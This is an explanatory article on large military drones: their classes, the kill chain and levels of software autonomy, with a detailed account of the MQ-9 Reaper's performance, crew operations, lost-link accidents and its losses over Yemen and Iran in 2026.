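# Military drones in the 2020s: endurance, stealth and autonomy from the MQ-9 Reaper to unmanned combat aircraft

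## Classes of large military drone and the tasks software can take over

A military drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. Some large ones have a wider wingspan than a short-haul airliner. They use ordinary runways, carry radar, cameras and often missiles, and in many cases fly for a day or longer. A pilot and a sensor operator usually control them by satellite link from a ground station, sometimes on another continent, but software does a growing share of the work.

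Two American aircraft set the pattern for large military drones. The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone, first went to war in 2001, and the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller aircraft used for both surveillance and strikes, entered service in 2007. For years they flew mostly where the enemy had few weapons that could reach them, but that can no longer be safely assumed. Reapers were reportedly among the first aircraft over Iran when the United States began Operation Epic Fury in February 2026, and Iranian air defences shot down a number of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Highlights the Value of Unmanned Aircraft*. Several countries are now building jet drones for defended airspace alongside the older types.

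### Three classes of aircraft

Medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones fly at roughly 3,000 to 15,000 metres for about a day or longer. Most have propellers, cruise at a few hundred kilometres an hour and carry any weapons under the wings. High-altitude long-endurance (HALE) drones fly above about 15,000 metres for at least as long. Their sensors cover far more ground from that height, and most carry no weapons. Unmanned combat aircraft are designed to fight in airspace that an enemy defends. They usually have jet engines, carry their weapons internally and sacrifice some endurance for speed and stealth.

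| Class | Example | Ceiling | Time in the air | Cruising speed | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALE | MQ-9A Reaper | 15,240 m | 27 hours | about 370 km/h | missiles and bombs under the wings |
| HALE | RQ-4B Global Hawk | about 18,300 m | over 32 hours | about 570 km/h | none |
| Unmanned combat aircraft | CH-7 (China) | about 13,000 m | over 10 hours | about 740 km/h | inside the airframe |

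The figures for the American drones come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* and *RQ-4 Global Hawk* entries. Those for the CH-7 are early design figures.

The boundaries between these classes are not sharp. European Security & Defence's *MALE and HALE Drone Developments* (2025) puts the ceilings of MALE drones between about 7,000 and 15,000 metres. The Reaper is at the upper limit, and an older Air Force fact sheet calls it a "medium-to-high altitude" aircraft. The newer MQ-9B is bigger and stays up longer but has a lower ceiling. Weapons do not reliably distinguish the classes either, since the Turkish Akinci, a twin-propeller MALE drone, can carry air-to-air missiles, which one would expect on a fighter. NATO sorts drones by weight instead, but its top class starts at 600 kg, as Janes' *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* notes, so it includes both the Reaper, at under five tonnes, and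 the Global Hawk, at almost fifteen.

### Why one airframe cannot have everything

The Reaper's weight limits help explain why militaries don't build a single aircraft that flies fast and far, carries a heavy load, stays up all day and hardly shows on radar. The Reaper weighs 2,223 kg empty and can take off at up to 4,760 kg (U.S. Air Force, 2015), which leaves about 2,540 kg for fuel and payload. A full tank weighs about 1,800 kg and a full payload 1,701 kg, so the aircraft cannot take off with both. With a full payload it can lift less than half a tank of fuel, which shortens its patrol.

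Flying faster also reduces endurance, because drag rises steeply with speed. Designers who want endurance therefore choose slow flight and long, narrow wings, which give lift with little drag but are a disadvantage at jet speeds. The extreme example is the PHASA-35, a British solar-powered drone that weighs 150 kg, has a 35-metre wingspan and flies at 93 km/h. Its theoretical endurance is up to a year, but its 15 kg payload is too small to make it a practical missile carrier.

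The slower a drone flies, the more of its time in the air it spends travelling to and from its patrol area. A Reaper that has to fly 1,000 km each way spends about five and a half of its 27 hours on the trip.

Stealth limits endurance and raises costs. It is usually measured by radar cross-section, the size a target appears to have on radar, given in square metres. This depends more on shape and material than on actual size. Missiles and fuel tanks under a wing send back strong echoes, so a stealthy aircraft has to carry them inside, in space that could have held more fuel. The extended-range Reaper gets seven extra hours of flight from fuel pods under its wings, an option that stealth designers mostly have to give up. Radar-absorbing materials and careful shaping also make an aircraft more expensive to build and maintain.

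The longer any aircraft stays over defended territory, the greater the chance that someone shoots it down. Losing a drone leaves no pilot to rescue, but budgets still limit how many aircraft a commander can afford to lose. Air forces can pay for stealth and own fewer aircraft, or they can buy "attritable" ones, cheap enough that commanders accept losing some in combat.

### The kill chain

All these aircraft serve the same sequence of tasks, which militaries call the kill chain: the steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. The American version has six steps, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes them roughly like this:

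1. Find: a sensor detects something that may be a target.
2. Fix: more sensors turn towards it to establish what it is and where it is, precisely enough for an attack. Staff estimate how long it will stay vulnerable.
3. Track: sensors keep hold of it. If they lose it, the crew has to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.
4. Target: staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to match, estimate the harm to people and property nearby, check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, and obtain approval. This can be the slowest step.
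5. Engage: commanders confirm that the target is hostile and order the attack, and the operator carries it out.
6. Assess: sensors look at the result, and staff may recommend a second strike.

For a bridge or a bunker, planners do most of this three or four days ahead. A dynamic target, such as a mobile missile launcher, appears during the operation, and the whole chain may have to be completed in minutes. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m. someone reported Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had hit. The chain was fast, but its success still depended on the second step, and Hussein survived. American troops captured him eight months later.

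An armed drone shortens the kill chain because one aircraft does several jobs. It can find and fix a target almost at once, and because its weapons are already overhead, the crew may also complete the "target" and "engage" steps without lengthy coordination. Software can shorten the chain further, but some of the time it saves may be time people would have used for checks.

### Five functions of autonomy

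*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues for judging autonomy by the tasks a machine performs by itself, rather than classing the whole machine as autonomous or not. It notes that autonomy in navigation raises far fewer worries than autonomy in targeting. For large drones, it helps to separate five functions.

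Flying and landing are the first tasks software can take over, and hardly anyone objects to this. An autopilot holds height and course, and on many drones software also takes off and lands the aircraft. SIPRI cites research that found fewer accidents when software handled take-off and landing than when a remote pilot did. If the radio or satellite connection to the operators fails, known as a lost link, the same software can return the aircraft to base or make an emergency landing.

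Most of the systems SIPRI examined navigated by following waypoints, which are coordinates entered by an operator, and relied on GPS to determine their position. An enemy can drown out GPS signals (jamming) or send false ones (spoofing). Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position from its measured movements, though the errors add up, or match camera images of the ground against stored ones. The Gray Eagle 25M, a recent US Army MALE drone, has both vision-based navigation and jam-resistant GPS. These first two functions make up flight autonomy.

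The third function is managing sensors and recognising objects. Software can point the camera, combine radar with infrared data and label the objects it detects. Traditional recognition software compares a signal with a library of templates. It could recognise tanks in the open but did much worse in bad weather or against a cluttered background. In 2017 SIPRI found that programs that learn from examples were used for this kind of recognition only in experimental research. By 2025 Baykar, the Akinci's maker, was advertising onboard artificial intelligence that combines sensor data in real time.

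The fourth function is choosing tactics, where software works out how to search an area, keep formation, avoid a radar or intercept another aircraft. This is a major aim of the US Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed fighters to fly with crewed ones. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2022 that the crewed aircraft would be "essentially calling plays" for the uncrewed ones. The third and fourth functions together make up mission autonomy.

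The fifth function is selecting a target and releasing a weapon. Engineers can automate it without first automating the other four. A landmine, for example, performs it crudely and performs none of the others. In 2017 SIPRI already counted 49 systems that could engage targets without a human decision, and 50 in which software helped with recognition but people decided whether to fire.

A hypothetical sortie shows how separate a drone's functions can be. A jet drone takes off under software control to look for a mobile missile launcher. An hour later, jamming cuts off its satellite signals, and it navigates by matching the ground below to stored images. Over the search area, software sweeps the radar, turns the infrared camera towards anything of the right length and marks one truck as a probable launcher. When an enemy radar comes on, software plots a new path behind a ridge, again without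 anyone touching a control.

A captain in a ground station now looks at the truck and thinks it could be a crane. She orders a second pass from the north, which shows launch tubes and also a house forty metres away with a light on. She declines to attack. Twenty minutes later the truck drives off. When it reaches open country, she picks the smaller of two bombs, gets a new damage estimate and her commander's approval, designates the truck and releases the weapon. If the link had failed before the release, the drone would have flown home with its bombs.

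Software ran the first four functions almost alone, and people made every decision in the fifth. But the captain looked at that truck because software had flagged it, and she never saw the vehicles it had not flagged.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines the three common terms for the captain's role, and many later writers use its definitions. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only when a person commands it to. A weapon with a human on the loop can select and attack targets by itself, while a person supervises and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects and attacks targets without any human input.

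Whether a human is in the loop depends on which loop is meant. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires. The missile then switches on its own radar, picks up the target and computes its own course. A human is in the loop if it includes the pilot's decision to fire, but not if it covers only the last stretch of flight. The "calling plays" arrangement is similarly ambiguous. Some would put the pilot on the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of it.

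The labels also don't indicate the quality of the human decision. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, makes this point in *The End of the Loop* (2026) with the example of C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as close to the limit of human reaction. The captain in the invented sortie had time to take a second look and wait. The operator and the captain both count as humans in the loop, as would a person who pressed "fire" whenever a red light came on.

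A better description of the human role would state how long the person has to decide, whether they can see anything besides the software's own output, whether their refusal would stop the attack, and whether they could refuse without wrecking their career. Supervision from on the loop often falls short on these points. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, Leins doubts that it gives anyone the chance to pause, question and stop a machine as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. From the start, Human Rights Watch treated weapons under very thin supervision as effectively out of the loop.

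DiNapoli would drop the loop language altogether, which goes a little far, because a weapon that waits for a command differs from one that does not. But the phrase is of little use unless the speaker names the function and describes what the person can actually do.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

For the fifth function, the most important distinction is between autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. A decision-support system finds, ranks or proposes targets and leaves the decision to people. Neither has to use artificial intelligence to meet its definition. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), autonomous weapon systems work only at the point of attack, while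 decision-support systems can shape the whole targeting process, from drawing up target lists days earlier to judging the damage afterwards.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also fail differently. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier will attack the bus unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if someone believes it and acts on it. Designers can limit the danger from autonomous weapons by restricting the types of target, the area and the length of the mission. Decision-support systems rely on a user who can challenge the output, but people tend to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. A busy officer with a long list of proposed targets can start approving them one after another, while formally still making every decision.

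A single machine can fall on either side of the line between the two. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator fires at the target the system has selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system fires by itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) discusses another borderline case, "last mile targeting", in which software takes over the end of an attack, for example after a drone has lost its connection to its operator. A person has still selected the target if the software can only follow the vehicle the operator chose, but if it may pick a different vehicle when it loses the first, the drone is an autonomous weapon for the last few seconds of its flight.

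## The MQ-9 Reaper: a day in the air under remote control

A pilot and a sensor operator on the ground decide where the MQ-9 Reaper looks and when it fires, so it is far from an autonomous weapon. Until recently, a crew also had to take off and land it manually. The Reaper is valuable because it can stay in the air for a long time and because crews in Nevada or South Dakota can fly it in shifts over the Middle East.

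### The aircraft and its successor

The Reaper is 11 metres long, with a 20-metre wingspan and a single propeller at the tail. A Honeywell turboprop, a small gas turbine that turns the propeller, supplies up to 900 horsepower (671 kW). According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet (2025), the main sensor turret combines daylight and infrared cameras with a laser rangefinder and a laser designator. The designator shines a laser on the target, and a missile or bomb steers towards the reflection. A synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the flight path into an image, even through cloud and darkness.

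The Reaper can carry up to eight Hellfires, which are laser-guided missiles for use against vehicles and people, or a mixture of Hellfires and 230 kg bombs. Some of the bombs follow a laser, some steer to GPS coordinates and some can do either, which helps when cloud hides the laser spot.

The manufacturer, General Atomics, now sells a larger version, the MQ-9B. The company's *MQ-9B SkyGuardian* (2026) lists a 24-metre wingspan, a maximum take-off weight of 5,670 kg and an endurance of 40 hours. The drone takes off and lands automatically, has de-icing equipment, and can detect and avoid other aircraft, because the company wants it to share civil airspace with airliners.

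An MQ-9B costs around $30 million, while the last Reapers the Air Force bought cost $16 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief* (2026). Reaper prices vary widely by source. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet* (2026) cites a Congressional Research Service estimate of $28 million and accident reports that valued lost aircraft at between $13 million and $26 million.

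### Where the 27 hours come from

In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag. Dividing the weight by the lift-to-drag ratio gives the drag, and drag times speed is the power the aircraft needs:

power = weight × speed ÷ lift-to-drag ratio

Take a Reaper with a full tank of 1,814 kg and no weapons. With an assumed 200 kg of sensors, it has a mass of about 3,330 kg when half the fuel is gone, which means a weight of 32,700 newtons. The other inputs are assumptions too:

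- a lift-to-drag ratio of 18
- a patrol speed of 80 metres per second, slower than the published cruising speed of about 103, because slower flight saves fuel
- a propeller that turns 80% of the engine's power into useful thrust
- an engine that burns 0.36 kg of fuel per kilowatt-hour.

The calculation then takes four steps:

1. Power needed: 32,700 × 80 ÷ 18 ≈ 145 kW
2. Engine power: 145 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 182 kW
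3. Fuel: 182 × 0.36 ≈ 65 kg an hour
4. Endurance: 1,814 ÷ 65 ≈ 28 hours

The result is about right, since the published figure is 27 hours and a crew would want some fuel left at landing. The close match is partly luck, because a lift-to-drag ratio of 16 would have given less than 25 hours. But the calculation shows that the aircraft can stay up so long because on patrol it needs little more than a quarter of its engine's rated power, about as much as a powerful family car can produce.

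Two real flights burned fuel at rates on either side of the estimate. In August 2025 an armed Reaper was burning 74 kg an hour on its way back from a 19-hour mission, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2026). An MQ-9B with nothing under its wings burned only 54 kg an hour while setting a company record of 48.2 hours in 2017, calculated from the fuel quantities in General Atomics' *MQ-9B SkyGuardian Remains Airborne for Over 48 Hours Non-stop* (2017). The MQ-9B is the heavier aircraft, but its longer wing is probably the main reason it burned less.

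Weapons under the wings add drag, but their weight matters more. *Improving the Design and Performance of MQ-9 Aircraft* (2025), an Australian design study, assumes that each pair of external weapons adds 4% to zero-lift drag, the drag that does not come from producing lift. If zero-lift drag is half the total, two pairs of weapons raise fuel use by about 4%. Extra weight raises fuel use more, because a heavier aircraft has more drag and must fly faster to keep the same lift-to-drag ratio. The engine power needed therefore rises in proportion to weight^1.5, so 10% more weight takes about 15% more fuel an hour.

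The same formula, with these corrections, gives the following estimates:

| Load | Fuel at take-off | Fuel burned per hour | Hours until the tank is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 1,814 kg | 65 kg | 28 |
| Sensors, four Hellfires and two 230 kg bombs | about 1,690 kg | 87 kg | 19 |
| Maximum payload | about 840 kg | 103 kg | 8 |

Wikipedia's *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper* lists the endurance of a fully armed Reaper as 14 hours, which falls between the last two rows. The extended-range version holds 50% more fuel than the standard aircraft but stays up only about 25% longer, because the extra fuel also adds weight.

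### Two crews and a satellite

For most of the Reaper's career, the Air Force divided each flight between two crews, an arrangement it calls remote split operations. A launch-and-recovery crew sat in a ground station near the runway of an airfield within reach of the patrol area. This crew controlled the takeoff over a direct radio link, which works only while the antenna has a clear line of sight to the aircraft. The contractor Amentum also supplies pilots and sensor operators for this job, so the crews were not always military.

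Once the aircraft was airborne, a second crew, usually in the United States, took control by satellite and flew the mission. At the end, they flew the Reaper back towards its airfield, and the local crew took over again to land it.

A local crew was needed because controlling the aircraft by satellite involves a delay. A communications satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 km up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach it and come back down. The picture and the pilot's command each have to make that trip, and equipment along the way adds more delay. Wikipedia gives a total of 1.2 seconds. An aircraft landing at 180 km/h covers 60 metres in that time, which makes it unsafe to land by hand in a crosswind. On patrol at several thousand metres, the delay rarely matters to the pilot, though a sensor operator following a car has to allow for it.

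The crew on the August 2025 mission controlled the aircraft from Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. The sensor operator had been in the ground station for eight hours when the pilot wanted a toilet break, so the operations supervisor took over the controls. The engine failed soon afterwards.

The software tried to restart the engine after five seconds and again about six minutes later. The crew then tried twice by hand. When these attempts failed, a liaison officer told them to attempt a soft landing, and the crew searched the desert for flat ground away from populated areas, changing their minds a few times. They lost the link below 2,000 feet. The Reaper came down near the chosen spot, its landing gear collapsed, and the Air Force wrote off $23.6 million.

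Investigators blamed a chafed wire in the fuel control unit. The aircraft was on its first flight with a replacement engine, and nobody had told the crew. Most military aircraft need a check flight after an engine change, but the Air Force does not require one for the Reaper.

### What one orbit takes

An orbit is one continuous patrol, so another aircraft has to arrive before the first one leaves. If the airfield is 1,000 km away and each Reaper carries the mixed weapon load in the table, a 19-hour flight includes about five and a half hours of travel and thirteen and a half over the patrol area. The orbit then needs nearly two flights a day. Two aircraft could just about manage that if nothing ever broke, but with repairs and inspections, three or four is more realistic. The Air Force's price for a Reaper "system" covers four aircraft, a ground station and a satellite link.

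The orbit also needs a pilot for 720 hours a month. The supervisor who was flying when the engine failed had logged 55 flying hours in the previous 30 days, and so had the sensor operator. At that rate, one orbit would need 13 pilots and 13 sensor operators. This is a rough estimate from a single crew, and the pilot had other duties. It also leaves out the mechanics, launch crews, intelligence analysts and the mission coordinator who sometimes joins the two operators. In the war with Iran, Reapers flew around a dozen orbits at a time, which on this estimate would have required more than 300 pilots and sensor operators.

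### When the link fails

A Reaper that loses contact flies an "emergency mission", a route of waypoints the crew loaded beforehand. Ideally the route brings the aircraft back within radio range of an airfield, where a local crew can take control and land it.

Crews sometimes cut the link on purpose. In one accident described by the U.S. Air Force, a Reaper's generator failed, leaving the aircraft on battery power. The remote crew programmed a route to an emergency airfield and switched off the satellite link to save electricity. The Reaper reached the airfield and the local crew gained control, but the battery was by then too weak for a safe landing, and supervisors told the local crew to crash the aircraft in the mountains.

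The software follows the route whether or not it still makes sense. In a 2017 accident that the U.S. Air Force investigated, a local crew had just taken over a returning Reaper when they lost its signal. They followed the procedure and cut their own signal to the aircraft, which made it start its emergency mission. The new route they had tried to send never arrived. The Reaper still had the distant crew's old route, with waypoints that nobody had deleted, so it turned away from the airfield where it was supposed to land. It did not have enough fuel to visit every waypoint and return, and it crashed two hours and 13 minutes later.

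Having no route can be just as bad. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a Reaper that was circling over the sea with electrical trouble when its battery gave out. The crew had not set an emergency mission, so the aircraft kept circling for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel. In both accidents the autopilot followed its instructions. It could not work out that the crew would now have wanted something else, and the crew could not correct it because the link was gone.

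When a Reaper loses contact with its crew, lost-link software flies it but cannot start an attack, because the aircraft releases a weapon only when its crew commands it.

### Who decides in a strike

Over Iran, Reapers spent much of their time hunting mobile missile launchers. Retired Brigadier General Houston Cantwell, a former Reaper pilot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aircraft's sensors let it complete the whole kill chain alone. A strike still involves several people. The exact chain of approval depends on the operation and its rules of engagement, but a strike on a launcher would typically go like this:

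Staff at an operations centre choose the area to search, perhaps after a satellite or another aircraft has detected something there. The pilot decides where to fly, and the sensor operator decides where to point the camera. If a long vehicle appears beside a warehouse, the sensor operator zooms in and uses the laser to measure its position. Analysts elsewhere watch the same video and help decide whether the vehicle is a launcher or a lorry carrying pipes. If it drives off, the sensor operator follows it with the camera while the pilot keeps the aircraft where the camera has a clear view.

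At the fourth step, a commander outside the ground station with authority over that kind of target approves or refuses the strike, on advice from staff and a lawyer. If the target threatens friendly troops, a trained controller on the ground often clears the attack instead. The crew can still hold fire if what they see no longer matches what the commander approved.

The pilot then releases the missile, and the sensor operator keeps the laser on the launcher until the missile hits. From several kilometres away, the missile's flight can take around half a minute, long enough for a child to walk into view. Because the missile follows the laser spot, the sensor operator may be able to steer it into open ground, though not in the last few seconds. Afterwards the crew keeps the camera on the wreck, analysts assess the damage, and the commander decides whether to strike again.

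Software keeps the aircraft circling, steadies the turret's picture and steers the missile towards the laser spot, but people find the launcher, identify it and choose to attack it.

### What software has taken over since

Take-off and landing have changed the most. General Atomics demonstrated both by satellite with an MQ-9B and expected this to remove the need for a pilot at the aircraft's base (General Atomics, 2018). An Air Force test squadron later landed a Reaper by satellite, with the crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The satellite link's delay matters less when onboard software makes the quick corrections. According to Air Force Reserve Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment*, crews could now divert to airfields with no launch-and-recovery team.

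Crews now fly the Reaper by satellite from takeoff to landing in combat, not just in tests. Cantwell told Task & Purpose that launch crews used to deploy around the world and "just take off and land". O'Shea, in *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW* (2026), describes a squadron that used to teach crews to take off and land by hand. On 13 October 2025, the squadron entered combat for the first time, flying every phase of the mission by satellite. The U.S. Air Force's January 2026 fact sheet lists control of the entire mission from the United States as the main way of operating the Reaper.

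The software can handle takeoff and landing by itself, but a human crew still has to watch to ensure safety, a spokesperson said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. The airfield also needs people to refuel, repair and arm the aircraft. The satellite link now matters during landing as well as on patrol, which gives an enemy more reason to jam it. The Air Force is working on connecting through large networks of low-orbit satellites, partly to make control harder to disrupt.

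One operator can also control up to three Reapers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The capability appears to be available, but public accounts do not show crews using it for strikes, and the standard crew is still two people per aircraft. It makes most sense on the way to and from the patrol area, when there is little to do. In the unarmed example with an airfield 1,000 km away, travel takes a fifth of the flight. Having one pilot control three aircraft during that time would save about 13% of pilot hours, which is useful but would not greatly change the size of a squadron. Larger savings would require one crew to watch several targets at once, and in a strike each target needs somebody's full attention.

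Onboard object recognition has advanced the least. In 2020, General Atomics tested a Reaper carrying Agile Condor, a pod whose computer could detect and classify objects in sensor data. The Air Force has since doubled the electrical power on Reapers to support future sensors and algorithms, and added jam-resistant GPS, but its current fact sheets do not list automatic target recognition among the aircraft's equipment. American forces have made more progress with such software on the ground, in the Maven system, which can search data from many aircraft at once.

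## Reaper losses over Yemen and Iran and the plan to replace the aircraft

The Reaper's relative safety ended over Yemen, where the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, have been shooting Reapers down since 2017.

### Yemen

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran*, the Houthis had brought down more than a dozen Reapers since late 2023, at least half a dozen of them in 2025. The Washington Times (2026) gives a total of 17 over nine years. The two figures are consistent, because three well-known shootdowns date from 2017 and 2019. *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026) gives more than 20 for 2024 and 2025 alone. The article appeared on an anti-war news site, and its figure may rest partly on the Houthis' own claims.

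Current and former officials told the magazine that missile systems with infrared sensors were particularly effective against Reapers in 2025. These sensors detect heat and emit no radar signal, so a crew gets little warning. A fighter pilot who spots the missile in time can still try to dodge it, and two F-16 pilots won Silver Stars for doing so over Yemen. A Reaper has much less chance of escape because it cruises at 370 km/h and its pilot controls it over a satellite link.

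### What Reapers did over Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. At the height of the air war, Reapers flew about a dozen orbits over Iran and concentrated on dynamic targets, such as missile and drone launchers and parked aircraft.

American forces hit about 13,000 targets in the six weeks before the April ceasefire. More than 4,000 of these were dynamic targets, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who did not say which aircraft hit them. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress that no other aircraft came close to the Reaper's number of strikes, but would not give the number.

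Reapers also helped with attacks by other aircraft. Videos released by the American command appear to show them pointing lasers at targets while fighters dropped the bombs, which let the Reapers save their own missiles. By 10 March, Caine said, Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90% and its drone attacks by 83%. The Reapers probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much because bombers and fighters were hitting launch sites and stockpiles at the same time.

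In April, after an F-15E fighter went down over Iran, Reapers protected its weapons officer on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they struck "military-aged males believed to be a threat" who came within three kilometres of the airman. Being a man of fighting age is not evidence of hostile intent, and the magazine does not explain what else the crews could see.

After the ceasefire reduced the fighting, the Reapers switched to enforcing the blockade of Iranian ports around the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran kept shooting at them.

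### How many were lost

The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft as lost or damaged since the war began, including 45 Reapers. The other drones on the list are three MQ-1s and an MQ-4C Triton, a naval relative of the Global Hawk. The service took its Reaper count from a Washington Post report of 13 August, which also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones*.

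Earlier and later counts differ, partly because they cover different periods:

| Date in 2026 | Reapers lost | Who gave the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 March | 10 or 11 | unnamed officials | war with Iran |
| mid-May | 24 | Congressional Research Service | war with Iran |
| 20 May | nearly 30 | unnamed officials | war with Iran |
| 14 June | at least 45 | The Washington Times | Middle East since 2017 |
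| 13 August | at least 45 | three unnamed officials | war with Iran |
| 20 October | 54 | Iran's Revolutionary Guards | war with Iran |

The two figures of 45 are easy to confuse. In June, The Washington Times added 28 Reapers lost in the war with Iran to the 17 lost to the Houthis. The August figure covers the war with Iran alone, so if both are right, the total since 2017 had reached about 62 by then. The August figure does not appear to be a repeat of the June number, because the three officials spoke specifically about the war with Iran, and in September the Air Force was still describing its rate of loss as "concerning".

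The June article, an AI-assisted summary of the newspaper's own reporting, also has problems. Its opening sentence dates the losses from the start of the Trump administration, although the Houthi figure goes back nine years. It also attributes to the Congressional Research Service a figure of 28 Reapers in a list of 42 aircraft, but the service's list up to mid-May includes 18 other aircraft, which leaves 24 Reapers.

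*USAF Scrambling To Buy What Few MQ-9 Reapers It Can Find* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) cites budget documents that put the Air Force's Reapers at 165 in October 2025. In May 2026, Lieutenant General David Tabor told senators that about 135 remained. The difference of 30 roughly matches the count of "nearly 30" losses from the same month. A year earlier the Air Force had 231 Reapers, but Houthi shootdowns cannot account for most of that drop, so retirements probably do.

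The Marine Corps had another 20 Reapers, which brings the pre-war fleet to about 185, not counting those of the intelligence agencies. The 45 Reapers lost made up 24% of that fleet. The Marines had lost none by August, so the Air Force had lost 27% of its own.

The true number of losses is probably above 45 by now. Officials said "at least" 45 in August, and the Congressional Research Service has had no newer American figure to use. The Iranian claim of 54 appears in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, in *«Черная полоса» для Пентагона* (2026). The claim is not absurd, although Iran has good reason to exaggerate. The Air Force lost at least 15 Reapers between late May and mid-August, more than one a week, and at that pace it would have passed 54 by late October.

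### Shot down, hit on the ground or out of contact

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that air defences shot down many of these Reapers and that Iran struck others on the ground at bases in the region. A fourth official told the Post that an unspecified number crashed after their communications link failed. The official did not explain why the links failed, so the cause could have been Iranian jamming or ordinary faults. Nobody has published how many Reapers were lost in each way.

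The missing breakdown of losses by cause matters because each cause needs a different remedy. Stealth would help an aircraft in flight, but one parked in the open needs a shelter or a more distant base. Better communications could reduce lost-link crashes, as could software that can do more than follow a preset route home. If half the losses happened on the ground or after a lost link, the Reaper's slow speed and large radar cross-section would explain much less of the total than most commentators assume.

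### What a lost Reaper costs

Officials and journalists quote prices from $16 million to $50 million for a Reaper, mostly because they are pricing different things. The $16 million figure comes from the Air Force's last contract, signed in 2020. About $30 million is the price of the MQ-9B, although some reports also give it for the older Reaper.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper* reports that Christopher Niemi, the general in charge of the Air Force's future requirements, told senators in May that a Reaper could cost up to $50 million, depending on its sensors. The Air Force now puts the price at $30 million to $50 million.

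Forty-five Reapers would be worth $720 million at the 2020 contract price, $1.35 billion at $30 million each, or $2.25 billion at the top price. The middle figure is the best guide to what the losses cost now, since the Air Force can no longer order at the 2020 price. The top figure is probably too high, because it assumes every lost aircraft carried the most expensive equipment.

### Most valuable or unsustainable

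In May, Wilsbach called the Reaper "perhaps the most valuable player" of the war. Two months later, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for a cheaper successor. Its request, *Massed Modular Aircraft* (2026), calls reliance on aircraft costing more than $30 million "unsustainable" against layered air defences. The two assessments are compatible, because an aircraft can be the best one available for a job and still be too expensive to lose at that rate.

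Wilsbach's case rests on the number of strikes and the absence of a crew. An aircraft has to circle over an area to find mobile launchers. Cantwell, the former Reaper pilot, argues that any aircraft doing this is very vulnerable, so he would rather it had no crew. Losing a crewed aircraft can also lead to further losses. During the rescue after the F-15E went down, American forces destroyed two of their own MC-130J transport aircraft, and a rescue helicopter was damaged.

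Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, told The Washington Times that the Reaper had proved "completely non-survivable" in the Middle East. She would spend the money on satellites and cheaper reconnaissance drones instead of more Reapers.

A rough calculation suggests that "completely" goes too far. Twelve orbits over 40 days come to about 11,500 hours on patrol. With 24 Reapers lost by mid-May, that is one loss for every 480 hours. At that rate, a patrol of thirteen and a half hours, as in the earlier example with an airfield 1,000 km away, had about a 1 in 36 chance of ending in a loss. The actual risk in flight may have been lower, because the 24 include aircraft hit on the ground and perhaps a few lost after the ceasefire, or higher, because Reapers probably did not keep up twelve orbits for the whole period.

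Still, 1 in 36 is very bad for an aircraft that nobody makes any more. At 24 losses every 40 days, the Air Force would run out of its 165 Reapers in about nine months. The Defense Innovation Unit has the stronger argument, especially for a war with China or Russia, whose air defences are more advanced than Iran's.

Losses alone don't show whether the Reaper was more vulnerable than a crewed aircraft. Cantwell noted in May that nobody outside the military knows how often Reapers orbited within range of Iranian missiles, compared with crewed aircraft. By the ceasefire, Iranian fire had brought down two crewed aircraft, an F-15E and an A-10. Suppose it had also shot down 20 Reapers, ten times as many. If Reapers had spent ten times as many hours within missile range, an hour in range would have been equally dangerous for both. If they had spent only twice as many, it would have been five times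 as dangerous for a Reaper.

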